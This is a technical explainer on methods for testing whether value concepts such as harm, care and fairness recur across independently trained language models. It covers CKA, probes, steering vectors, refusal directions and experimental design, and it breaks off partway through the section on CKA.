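# Testing whether value concepts recur across independently trained models: CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes, stitching and steering-vector transfer

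## What would count as the same value concept in two models

A language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict what comes next. Two models from different companies, or from one company but with different random starting weights, may both treat a request for bomb instructions differently from a request for a cake recipe. To find out whether both models draw that distinction in the same way, researchers run the same texts through each and compare the numbers inside. Distinctions such as harmful versus harmless or fair versus unfair are value concepts. If they recur across models, a tool that detects or corrects one model's handling of harm has some chance of working on another. But "the same" can mean several things, and the available methods do not all test for the same meaning.

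### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a vector, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3 had 96. An activation is the vector a model computes for an input at one layer and one token position.

Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer applies a linear projection to this sum, computes something from the result, and adds its output back. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so researchers usually look for concepts there. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

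### Finding a concept in the activations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, give a worked example with moral content. They start from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, and from short scenarios that each carry one of these labels. They run every scenario through a model and keep the residual-stream activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token. For Care, they average over the Care scenarios $\mathcal{A}$ and subtract the average over a set of contrast scenarios $\mathcal{B}$:

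$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbf{h}_i - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}} \mathbf{h}_j$$

This vector is the mean difference, computed separately for each layer. The contrast scenarios come either from the other foundations or from breaches of convention, and the choice changes what the vector means. Subtracting the other foundations from Care isolates what is special to Care among moral matters, while subtracting convention also keeps whatever all moral violations have in common. So asking whether two models agree about Care only makes sense if both use the same contrast.

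Yu and colleagues measure the concept in a new text by scaling $\mathbf{v}$ to length one and taking its dot product with the text's activation. They tested this on Reddit posts with human moral labels, which the models never saw. A probe is a more flexible way to detect the concept. It is a classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled activations to predict whether the concept is present. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says that probes most often target the residual stream and that researchers often use them to shortlist layers for later intervention.

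The intervention itself is simple. Yu and colleagues replace the activation $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. A vector used in this way is a steering vector. Across 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral lines, they report that such vectors shift moral outputs in predictable directions. Steering adds something that reading lacks, because probing, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, is a correlational method. (The best direction for reading a concept and the best one for steering with it can also differ, even inside one model.)

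### Why the coordinates do not line up

The cosine between two models' Care vectors is undefined if the vectors have different numbers of dimensions, such as 3,584 and 4,096. If the dimensions happen to match, the cosine can be computed, but it means very little.

Suppose we pick any rotation $\mathbf{Q}$, apply it to the output of everything that writes to a transformer's residual stream, and build the reverse rotation into everything that reads from it. Each activation $\mathbf{h}$ becomes $\mathbf{h}\mathbf{Q}$, but every reader undoes the rotation, so the model's outputs stay the same. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, states this as a theorem for transformers with RMSNorm, a normalisation step that rescales a vector by its overall size, regardless of its direction. The same paper shows how to convert networks with the other common normalisation step, LayerNorm,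 into this form. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model, and the loss changed by much less than it varies between random seeds.

The two models compute exactly the same function, but the Care vector has changed from $\mathbf{v}$ to $\mathbf{v}\mathbf{Q}$. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a randomly rotated copy of it has a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{D}$, or about 0.016 at width 4,096. Comparing the two vectors directly would therefore make the models' concepts of Care look unrelated.

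Training from a new seed does something similar, since the model can settle on different coordinates. Inside the feed-forward layers, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so one can reorder the neurons but in general not rotate them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used both rotation and reordering to align independently trained GPT-2 models. They searched for one global rotation of the residual stream, a reordering of the neurons in each feed-forward layer and a matching of the attention heads, then blended the weights of the two aligned models in varying proportions. The blends lost little or no performance compared with the originals, so much of the apparent difference between those models came from their coordinates. But GPT-2 is small and old, and the networks shared a design, so we can't assume from this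 experiment that a Llama model and a Qwen model differ only by a rotation.

The coordinates are not perfectly arbitrary in practice either. In a model with 1,280 residual coordinates, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 produced extreme values in a typical layer. If the axes were random, those values would have been spread across many coordinates. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the computer stores the weights.

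### What a metric may ignore

The activations of $N$ texts in one model form a table $\mathbf{R}$, with one row per text and one column per coordinate, and the other model's activations for the same texts form $\mathbf{R}'$. A similarity metric turns the two tables into one number. Because of the problem with coordinates, that number should stay the same under some transformations of the tables, and choosing those transformations amounts to defining "the same". *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such metrics by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists six groups of transformations. Most of the argument is about permutations, rotations with scaling, and invertible linear maps.

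Under a metric that ignores only permutations, $\mathbf{R} \mapsto \mathbf{R}\mathbf{P}$, a concept recurs if the neurons of the two models can be paired so that paired neurons respond to the same texts. This standard assumes that individual neurons carry meaning. It is sensible inside feed-forward layers but too strict in the residual stream, where a rotated copy of a model would fail to match the original.

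Rotation (including reflection) with scaling, $\mathbf{R} \mapsto a\mathbf{R}\mathbf{Q}$ with $\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{I}$, preserves every angle between texts and every ratio of distances. "The same" now means the same shape, so if one model places a story about theft twice as close to a story about fraud as to one about littering, the other must too.

An invertible linear map, $\mathbf{R} \mapsto \mathbf{R}\mathbf{A}$, can stretch and shear the shape of a representation beyond recognition, but it preserves everything a linear probe can read. If a probe $\mathbf{w}$ produces the readings $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{w}$ in the original activation table, then the probe $\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{w}$ produces the same readings in the transformed one, because $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{R}\mathbf{w}$. If representations related by such a map count as the same, a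 model in which harmfulness dominates the activations can match one in which it is a faint trace, provided a linear probe can read it in both. That may be fine for someone building a detector, but a metric based on this standard can't show how prominent harm is in the model's overall organisation.

Klabunde and colleagues recount the dispute over this choice. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued for ignoring all invertible linear maps because the next linear layer could undo any of them without changing the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA, replied that training itself is sensitive to such maps, and that the standard breaks down when there are more coordinates than texts. With 300 texts and a width of 4,096, for example, the equation $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{R}'$ has an invertible solution for practically any two tables, even if one contains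 random numbers, so the standard would count them as the same. Anyone working with a small set of moral scenarios has this problem.

The architecture only partly settles which transformations a similarity metric should disregard. Every layer reads and writes through general linear maps, which favours Raghu's side, but the normalisation step in between is compatible only with rotations. For the residual stream, rotation with scaling looks like the safer default. Linear CKA is invariant to exactly those transformations and to constant shifts of the activations. Plain Procrustes alignment is invariant to rotations but not to overall size, unless the researcher normalises first. SVCCA's correlation step is invariant to any invertible linear map, but only within the high-variance directions it has already selected, and that selection depends on the original shape of the activations. Scores can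 also vary between implementations of the same metric. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 distinct variants of CKA in five code repositories, with widely different scores on identical data.

### Four claims of increasing strength

The sentence "both models represent fairness" can stand for at least four different claims.

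It may mean only that the concept is decodable: a probe trained separately in each model can tell fair from unfair. This is a low bar. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, for six moral foundations and for six matched concepts with no moral content. The non-moral probes all reached an accuracy of 1.00 and the moral ones between 0.94 and 1.00. If nearly any distinction with a clean contrast set is decodable, then finding fairness decodable in two models says little about fairness. The difference in that study lay in the geometry. The moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26 with one another, and the non-moral ones 0.013, which is no more than chance. (What the moral directions share may still be emotional tone; the study leaves that open.)

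A stronger claim is that both models arrange the texts alike, so that texts close together in one are close together in the other. This comparison has the advantage of needing no labels, but without them, two models can share an arrangement that mostly reflects topic or length rather than values.

A still stronger claim is that the concept transfers between the models. To test this, a researcher fits a map from one model's activations to the other's on texts unrelated to the concept, freezes the map, and applies it to the fairness probe or the fairness mean difference. The texts must be unrelated because a map fitted on the fairness texts could learn to put the fair ones on the correct side of the probe's decision boundary.

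The strongest claim is that a representation carried from one model to another functions the same way in the second model. A Care vector from the first model, added to the second model's activations, should change its behaviour the way its own Care vector does. Alternatively, the second model's later layers should work properly on activations from the first model's early layers, which model stitching tests.

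| Claim | Method that tests it | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable in both models | A separate probe in each | Whether the two have anything more in common |
| Both models arrange the texts alike | CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes alignment | Whether the value concept has any part in the likeness |
| A map fitted on other material carries the concept across | Transfer of a probe or mean difference, scored on new texts | Whether the receiving model uses what arrives |
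| The carried representation does the same work | Model stitching; steering-vector transfer | Whether the model relies on it when nobody intervenes |

The criteria are ranked by how demanding they are, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the less demanding ones. A flexible linear map can stretch the activation space, so it can carry a concept between models that arrange their texts quite differently. Klabunde and colleagues also warn against expecting internal and behavioural similarity to move together. If two models behave differently, their activations must differ somewhere before the final output layer, but two models that behave alike may produce that behaviour in different ways.

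### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) prompted much of the recent interest in these comparisons. It proposes that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, images and sentences are different projections of one world, and a network that gets good enough at predicting either has to recover the structure behind both. The paper suggests three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

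Of the four claims, Huh and colleagues' own measurements concern the one about arrangement. They counted how many of an item's nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in another. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones resembled each other more, and better language models agreed more with vision models. The agreement between language and vision rose only to 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether to call that strong. They also allow that researchers' wish to build human-like systems may itself make models more alike.

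Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenged their evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, finding that the convergence in overall structure largely disappears after correcting for model size, though agreement about near neighbours remains. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that, without a better criterion for what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlation for real convergence.

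Value concepts are an awkward case for the hypothesis. One of its reviewers asked how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and Huh and colleagues accept this as a limitation. Two language models avoid this problem because both were trained on text in which people argue about free speech, but a match between them may then come from that shared training material. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For values, that structure could be no more than the way people write about right and wrong.

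### Agreement with humans, and with behaviour

Even a perfect match between two models would not show that their concept is the human one. Both could have a "harmfulness" direction that actually tracks violent vocabulary, and comparing them would not reveal the error. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a representation recurs across models from whether any human concept adequately describes it. They argue that independently trained models could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept. They also point out that probes and contrast sets begin with human labels, so these methods mostly sample the region where models and people already overlap. Comparing the models with human judgments, as Yu and colleagues do using labelled Reddit posts, is a separate test.

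Agreement also doesn't show whether either model acts on the concept. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a medical case, with one Llama and one Qwen model, in which a signal was readable from the residual stream but adding a fixed vector did not correct the errors. Successful steering shows that adding a direction can change behaviour, but the model may not use that direction otherwise. Testing whether it does requires removing the direction. Arditi and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues cite, found a direction for refusing requests. Adding it made models refuse more, and removing it made them refuse much less.

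## Choosing the models, the texts and the layers

Before computing any score, a researcher has to choose the models, the texts to run through them, and the layers to compare. A bad choice can produce a false match between value concepts or hide a real one, and no similarity metric will correct the error afterwards.

### A ladder of models

Two models may match because of something they share, such as their design or training data, so it helps to rank pairs of models by how much their design and training differ. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) groups its models this way. The most similar models differ only in their random seed. The next group has the same architecture but small changes to the training recipe or corpus, and the one after that has models of similar size with larger changes, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A study of value concepts would also benefit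 from including models of different sizes and from different developers.

| Pair | What differs | What stays the same | Public examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of one recipe | Starting weights, usually also the order of the data | Architecture, size, corpus, tokenizer | PolyPythias, MultiBERTs |
| One design, two corpora | Training data | Architecture and size | DataDecide models trained on C4 and on Dolma |
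| Two sizes in one family | Width and depth | Most of the data and recipe | Llama-3.1 8B and 70B |
| Two generations from one developer | Data, training procedure, sometimes architecture | Tokenizer, probably much of the data | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 |
| Two families | Developer, tokenizer, corpus, safety tuning | The transformer design and an unknown share of the data | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B |

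Several sets of models trained from different random seeds are free to download. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to Pythia, an open suite of language models, making ten seeds at each of five sizes. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supplies 25 copies of BERT-Base, an older model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. These copies give 300 pairs to compare, but they come from only 25 training runs, so treating the pairs as independent observations would make an average similarity look far too precise. *The MultiBERTs* also provides the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for estimating uncertainty across seeds. Each run is also worth checking for faults, because a broken run could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models don't converge with one another. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out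 one of five public GPT-2 Medium runs because of a known problem.

The trouble with these suites is that they are small. The largest PolyPythias model has 410 million parameters, and none of the suites includes chat models trained to refuse requests. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the next-token predictions of reseeded models diverge. Larger models grew alike again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable on infrequent words and content words than on frequent words and function words. Moral vocabulary consists of content words, so small reseeded models may agree least in exactly the part of language that matters here. (These are results about outputs, and the activations could behave differently.)

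### Why model families are not independent

A match between Llama and Qwen is better evidence than a match between two seeds, but the two models are not fully independent because both developers train on text from the web. Neither has published its corpus, so outsiders can't measure the overlap. Corpora with different names can also overlap. C4 and Dolma, for example, both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

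Developers also train models on other models' outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on text from its R1 model, so it belongs to two families. Its name shows both sources, but nothing reveals the overlap when a developer uses another model's text without saying so or crawls web pages that a chatbot wrote.

Safety tuning is a third source of similarity. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, note that developers usually train chat models to refuse with certain fixed phrases, such as "Sorry, I cannot". Two models could therefore look similar on harmful requests because their developers trained them to refuse in similar ways.

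### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Comparing base models, which have only been pretrained on text, removes much of that last problem. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives a reason to include both versions. The study followed 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints from every stage of training. It represented moral content by three mean differences, each from a different dataset. Cosines make sense here because all the checkpoints belong to one line of training and share coordinates.

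By the end of pretraining, the moral directions had reached a cosine of 0.999 with their final pretrained form. Instruction tuning then turned them by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and later stages left them there. The direction that separates refused from answered requests had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.070 for random directions with matched variance. In this model, the moral content therefore formed during pretraining, while the refusal direction formed largely afterwards.

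If two base models represent harm similarly, refusal training can explain the similarity only if chatbot transcripts got into the pretraining data. The tuned versions need a separate comparison because tuning affects model families differently. In the seven base and instruct pairs that Yu and colleagues compared, tuning made Care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five moral foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B.

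### Building the contrast set

For harmfulness, the easy method is to take harmful requests from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a general collection. Zhao and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, JBB and Sorry-Bench, and their harmless ones mainly from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two groups of requests then differ in topic, tone and phrasing as well as in harm, and the mean difference reflects all four.

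Twin requests are stricter. One of Reblitz-Richardson's illustrations pairs a request for help embezzling from an employer with one for help managing the employer's funds honestly, keeping the topic and opening words the same. The vocabulary still differs, so the set also needs harmless texts that sound dangerous, like Zhao and colleagues' example "how to kill the lights in my room?" The public benchmark XSTest collects such requests. Reblitz-Richardson also used a five-step series of requests, from planning a monthly budget to laundering money. If a supposed harm direction responds only to alarming words, its readings should jump where those words appear instead of rising steadily along the series.

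Tests of moral foundations also need a control for rule-breaking itself, and Yu and colleagues provide one with scenarios about breaches of convention. They started from a published set of vignettes, had GPT-5 mini write more until each category had a little over 200, and had human experts check the result. Every vignette is a single sentence in the same observational style.

Yu and colleagues also published the length and sentiment of each category, so readers can check for remaining differences. The Loyalty vignettes average 14.7 words and the convention vignettes 11.9, a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations. If the word counts are roughly normal, a classifier using only length could tell these two categories apart about 80% of the time. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, Loyalty scores +0.21 and Authority −0.19, a gap of 1.4 standard deviations. Yu and colleagues are right that the moral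 categories aren't uniformly more negative than the conventions, but sentiment could still confound individual contrasts. Their test on Reddit posts helps, because there is no reason for length to follow the same pattern there. Matching length and sentiment within each pair from the start would be safer.

Both texts in a pair should also use the same sentence frame and, for a chat model, the same template. Paraphrasing the texts is a useful last check. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the moral contrasts, and accuracy was at least as high on the paraphrases as on the originals, so memorised sentences are unlikely to explain the directions.

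### Why one set of texts is not enough

A clean contrast set can still be too narrow. In OLMo-3, the direction from a dataset of fables had a cosine of 0.53 with the pooled moral direction, while the direction from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgements, had a cosine of 0.36. The moral direction found therefore depends on the dataset even within a single model, which is another reason to give both models the same texts.

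Even when two models are given the same texts, how similar they appear can depend on which texts are used. The best evidence for this kind of dependence on inputs comes from vision. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) ran 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. For each dataset, they used CKA, which compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs, to measure the similarity of every pair of models. They then tested whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also most similar on another.

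The correlation between datasets averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). The ordering of model pairs by similarity was therefore largely the same across datasets, but at a typical correlation, the similarities on one dataset explain only a little over half of the variance on another. Pairs with middling similarity varied most. Similarities on a few specialised datasets, such as medical scans and photographs of aircraft, correlated poorly with those on almost all the others.

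It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Similarities were most consistent among vision models trained without labels, and language models also learn without labels during pretraining, which is mildly encouraging. But a few hundred moral scenarios look more like a specialised dataset than a general one. An easy precaution is to use several text sets from different sources and report the score for each separately.

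### Harmfulness is not refusal

A chat model that refuses a request has usually classed it as harmful, so it is tempting to treat the refusal direction as the model's concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-instruct-8B and Qwen2-instruct-7B. They read activations at two places: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow the instruction and hand the turn to the model. At each place they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered, and scored any other activation $\mathbf{h}$ by which average it resembled more:

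$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

The two averages differ in both harm and refusal, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered mostly fell on the harmful side, and harmless requests that it refused fell on the harmless side. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them. (In Llama2 this appeared only in the later layers.)

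In Llama2, the harmfulness direction from the instruction token and the refusal direction from the template token had an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.57 between held-out refused requests and the refusal direction. Checking only whether steering caused refusals might have missed the difference, since in Llama3 either direction could make the model refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. So Zhao and colleagues added a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Because the two directions push the answer opposite ways, this test is stronger evidence that they differ than the low cosine, which may arise simply because different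 token positions carry different information.

### What refusal depends on in four models

Even if harm and refusal are separate, refusal must depend on something, and Reblitz-Richardson asked whether that is harm alone or moral content more broadly. The test used the twin requests. The experimenter replaces part of one twin's activation with the corresponding part from the other, and records how far two readings move: one for refusal and one for moral judgement. When the swap covers only $k$ moral directions, the transfer is

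$$R(k) = \frac{\text{change in the reading when only the } k \text{ directions are swapped}}{\text{change when everything is swapped}}$$

In OLMo-3-7B, with 42 pairs of twins, the transfer to judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.66 as $k$ increased from 1 to 16. The transfer to refusal levelled off at 0.27 with three directions, while swapping a single harm direction gave 0.33. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm and on little other moral content.

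| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgement | Transfer to refusal from harm alone | Cosine of refusal and judgement directions (95th percentile for chance) | What refusal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.10 (0.41) | Harm |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.08 (0.51) | Broad moral content |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.32 (0.42) | Indeterminate |
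| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | Harm, judging by cosines only |

Reblitz-Richardson did not run the swapping experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model's refusal direction, measured while it reasons, had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the remaining moral content. The cosine with harm was 0.977 at the last instruction token, but Reblitz-Richardson sets that figure aside because the two directions there come from overlapping prompts, which makes the comparison close to circular.

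The swaps suggest that Llama's refusals depend on much the same moral content as its judgements, even though its cosine between the two is the lowest in the table. Cosines alone would have pointed to the opposite conclusion.

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated Zhao and colleagues' steering test. The harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result did not replicate in a stricter test that used steering vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison. In that test, the harm direction flipped no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal claim now depends on the Qwen model. A long enough steering vector can change a model's answers whatever its direction, so a steering result without those controls is weak evidence about a concept.

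This is one preprint by a single author, who registered the decision rules in advance but had few pairs of twins. For OLMo, the 95% interval for the difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and by the study's estimate, resolving that difference would take about 140 pairs. The four models also differ in size, tokenizer and training, so we can't tell from the table why their refusals differ.

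If a researcher sorts texts by whether the model refused them, reads the last template token and finds that two chat models match, the match may only mean that both learned to refuse the same sorts of request. Refusal may even match more closely across models than harmfulness does, because Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions stay similar across categories of risk while harmfulness directions vary. The researcher can avoid this confusion by collecting all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered requests. A harm direction computed only among answered requests can't reflect the difference between refusing and answering.

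### Which layer

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, Qwen2.5-7B has 28 and GPT-OSS-20B has 24, so the same layer number doesn't correspond to the same stage of processing. The simplest fix is to match relative depth, pairing layer $\ell$ of $L$ with the layer nearest to $\ell L'/L$ in a model with $L'$ layers. Halfway through, that gives layers 16, 14 and 12, which Reblitz-Richardson reads by default. The rule prevents researchers from picking favourable layers, but it assumes that a concept forms at the same relative depth in every model.

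Layers at the same relative depth may not align equally well with moral concepts in different models. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many narrow features, to see where in the network features line up with the moral foundations. The alignment peaked around layers 15 to 19 in two Llama models, in early and late layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and near the end in Qwen3-30B. Matching layers by relative depth would then compare the Llama layers where alignment is strongest with some of the Qwen layers where it is weakest.

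The opposite approach is to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best pair. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that means 896 comparisons, and the best of them will look like a good match even if the models have nothing in common. A sensible compromise is to choose the layer within each model, using texts left out of the final comparison. Among the layers where the direction had the right sign, Yu and colleagues took the one that best separated a foundation from mere convention. The sign condition matters because the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

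A poor choice of layer can reverse a result. Reblitz-Richardson compared the effect of adding harmful content to a request with the effect of removing it, on a scale where +1 means that only adding matters and −1 means that only removing matters. Llama scored +0.82 at layer 16 and −0.28 at layer 12, probably because its refusal is already determined by layer 16, so removing harmful content there is too late to change it. OLMo scored −0.54 at layer 12, so the apparently opposite behaviour of the two models shrank to a difference too small to confirm with the data. The contrast in the table above also depends on the layer. OLMo's judgement figure exceeds its refusal figure by 0.42 at layer 16, which the table uses for OLMo, but by only 0.10 at layer 12, which it uses for Llama.

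### Which token

Yu and colleagues used activations at the last token of each text, while Reblitz-Richardson averaged them over all content tokens for the moral directions. Averaging helps when comparing models from different families, because their tokenizers split the same text differently and the last token may be a whole word in one model and a fragment in another. For harmful requests, though, Zhao and colleagues saw the clearest grouping by harm at the last instruction token, so it makes sense to report both the averaged and last-token results.

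The last template token is a poor place to look for values. Base models have no template and therefore no such token, and in chat models the activations there are unusually cramped. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. If the variance spreads evenly over $m$ axes, the ratio is $m$. At the last template token it lay between about 8 and 15 in all four models, against more than 30 at content tokens in the three where the study reports it. With only ten effective dimensions, the typical chance cosine rises to about 0.32, which can pass for a respectable match.

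Outlier coordinates also complicate comparisons between models. A single coordinate accounted for 59% of the activation variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.4% in OLMo-3. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes this imbalance but changes what a similarity score measures, so researchers should compute the scores with and without this scaling.

### A worked design

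To test whether open-weight models share a concept of harmfulness, for example, one could use Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, each in base and instruct versions. This gives six cross-family pairs of base models and six of instruct models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B add a comparison across sizes. The ten PolyPythias models with 410 million parameters show the effect of changing the seed, if a probe can find harmfulness in models that small.

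The texts could be 900 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless version: 300 pairs of requests, 300 of one-sentence scenarios and 300 adapted from real online posts. From each source, 100 pairs would be used to choose the layers and the other 200 to measure similarity. Yu and colleagues had roughly 200 per category. That number should give a stable direction, since Reblitz-Richardson's refusal directions, computed from 400 prompts on each side, had a split-half reliability of 0.99.

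The two texts in each pair should differ in length by no more than about a word. Three control sets of 200 pairs cover the main things that could be mistaken for harm: unpleasant against pleasant events with no wrongdoing, broken conventions against ordinary conduct, and harmless texts with and without violent words. For the chat models, the researcher keeps adding requests until every combination of harm and refusal has at least 50 examples.

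Before computing any cross-model score, the researcher writes down and dates the following:

- the contrast, and the token position (the average over content tokens, with the last instruction token as a check)
- the rule for choosing layers, and whether to rescale the coordinates
- the similarity metric, down to the implementation
- the main comparison, here between base models of different families
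- the result that would count as a failure to match.

Reblitz-Richardson published a plan of this kind, with dated amendments, but still lists the choice of layer 12 as a decision that could have been different.

A match that appears only between instruct models, and only at the last template token, suggests that the models share a way of refusing. If the unpleasant and pleasant events match as well as the harmful and harmless twins, the models may share only a sense of what is unpleasant. A match that appears in the requests but not in the scenarios and posts probably comes from how the requests are worded. A match that appears in all these comparisons could still come from web pages that all four developers used, and no choice among these models can rule that out.

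## Comparing whole layers with CKA

Running the same texts through both models produces two tables of activations, with a row for each text but no shared coordinates. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't need shared coordinates because it compares how similar the texts are to one another in each model. It works for models of different widths and is very widely used, but it can give a high score to models that have nothing in common.

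### The calculation

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, set out the version that most studies use, linear CKA. Call the two activation tables $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$, each with $n$ rows. First, subtract from every column its own mean, so that each text is described by how it differs from the average text. Then compute $\mathbf{K} = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$ and $\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{Y}\mathbf{Y}^\top$. Entry $(i,j)$ of $\mathbf{K}$ is the dot product of texts $i$ and $j$ in the first model, which is positive if they differ from the average in similar ways and negative if they differ in opposite ways. Both tables are $n \times n$, whatever the widths of the models. Finally, multiply the two tables entry by entry, add everything up, and divide by the sizes of the tables:

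$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \mathbf{K}, \mathbf{L}\rangle_F}{\|\mathbf{K}\|_F\,\|\mathbf{L}\|_F} = \frac{\|\mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{X}\|_F^2}{\|\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}\|_F\,\|\mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{Y}\|_F}$$

Here $\langle \mathbf{K}, \mathbf{L}\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The form on the right gives the same number and is quicker to compute when there are more texts than coordinates. Centering makes the entries of $\mathbf{K}$ and of $\mathbf{L}$ average zero, so CKA is the ordinary correlation between the two similarity tables. It ranges from 0 to 1.

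For example, suppose two models process four texts: a question and a statement about cooking, and a question and a statement about sport. Model A has one coordinate, which is +1 for cooking and −1 for sport. Model B has the same coordinate and a second that is +1 for questions and −1 for statements. In A's table, texts on the same topic have a similarity of +1 and texts on different topics have a similarity of −1. In B's table, each text has a similarity of 2 with itself, −2 with the text that differs in both respects, and 0 with the other two. The products of matching entries add up to 16 and the tables' sizes are 4 and $\sqrt{32}$, so CKA is $16/(4\sqrt{32})$, or about 0.71.

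The invariances listed earlier follow from the formula. Rotating the activations changes no dot product, since $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q})^\top = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$. An overall rescaling cancels in the fraction, and centering removes any constant shift. But stretching one direction relative to the others changes the score.

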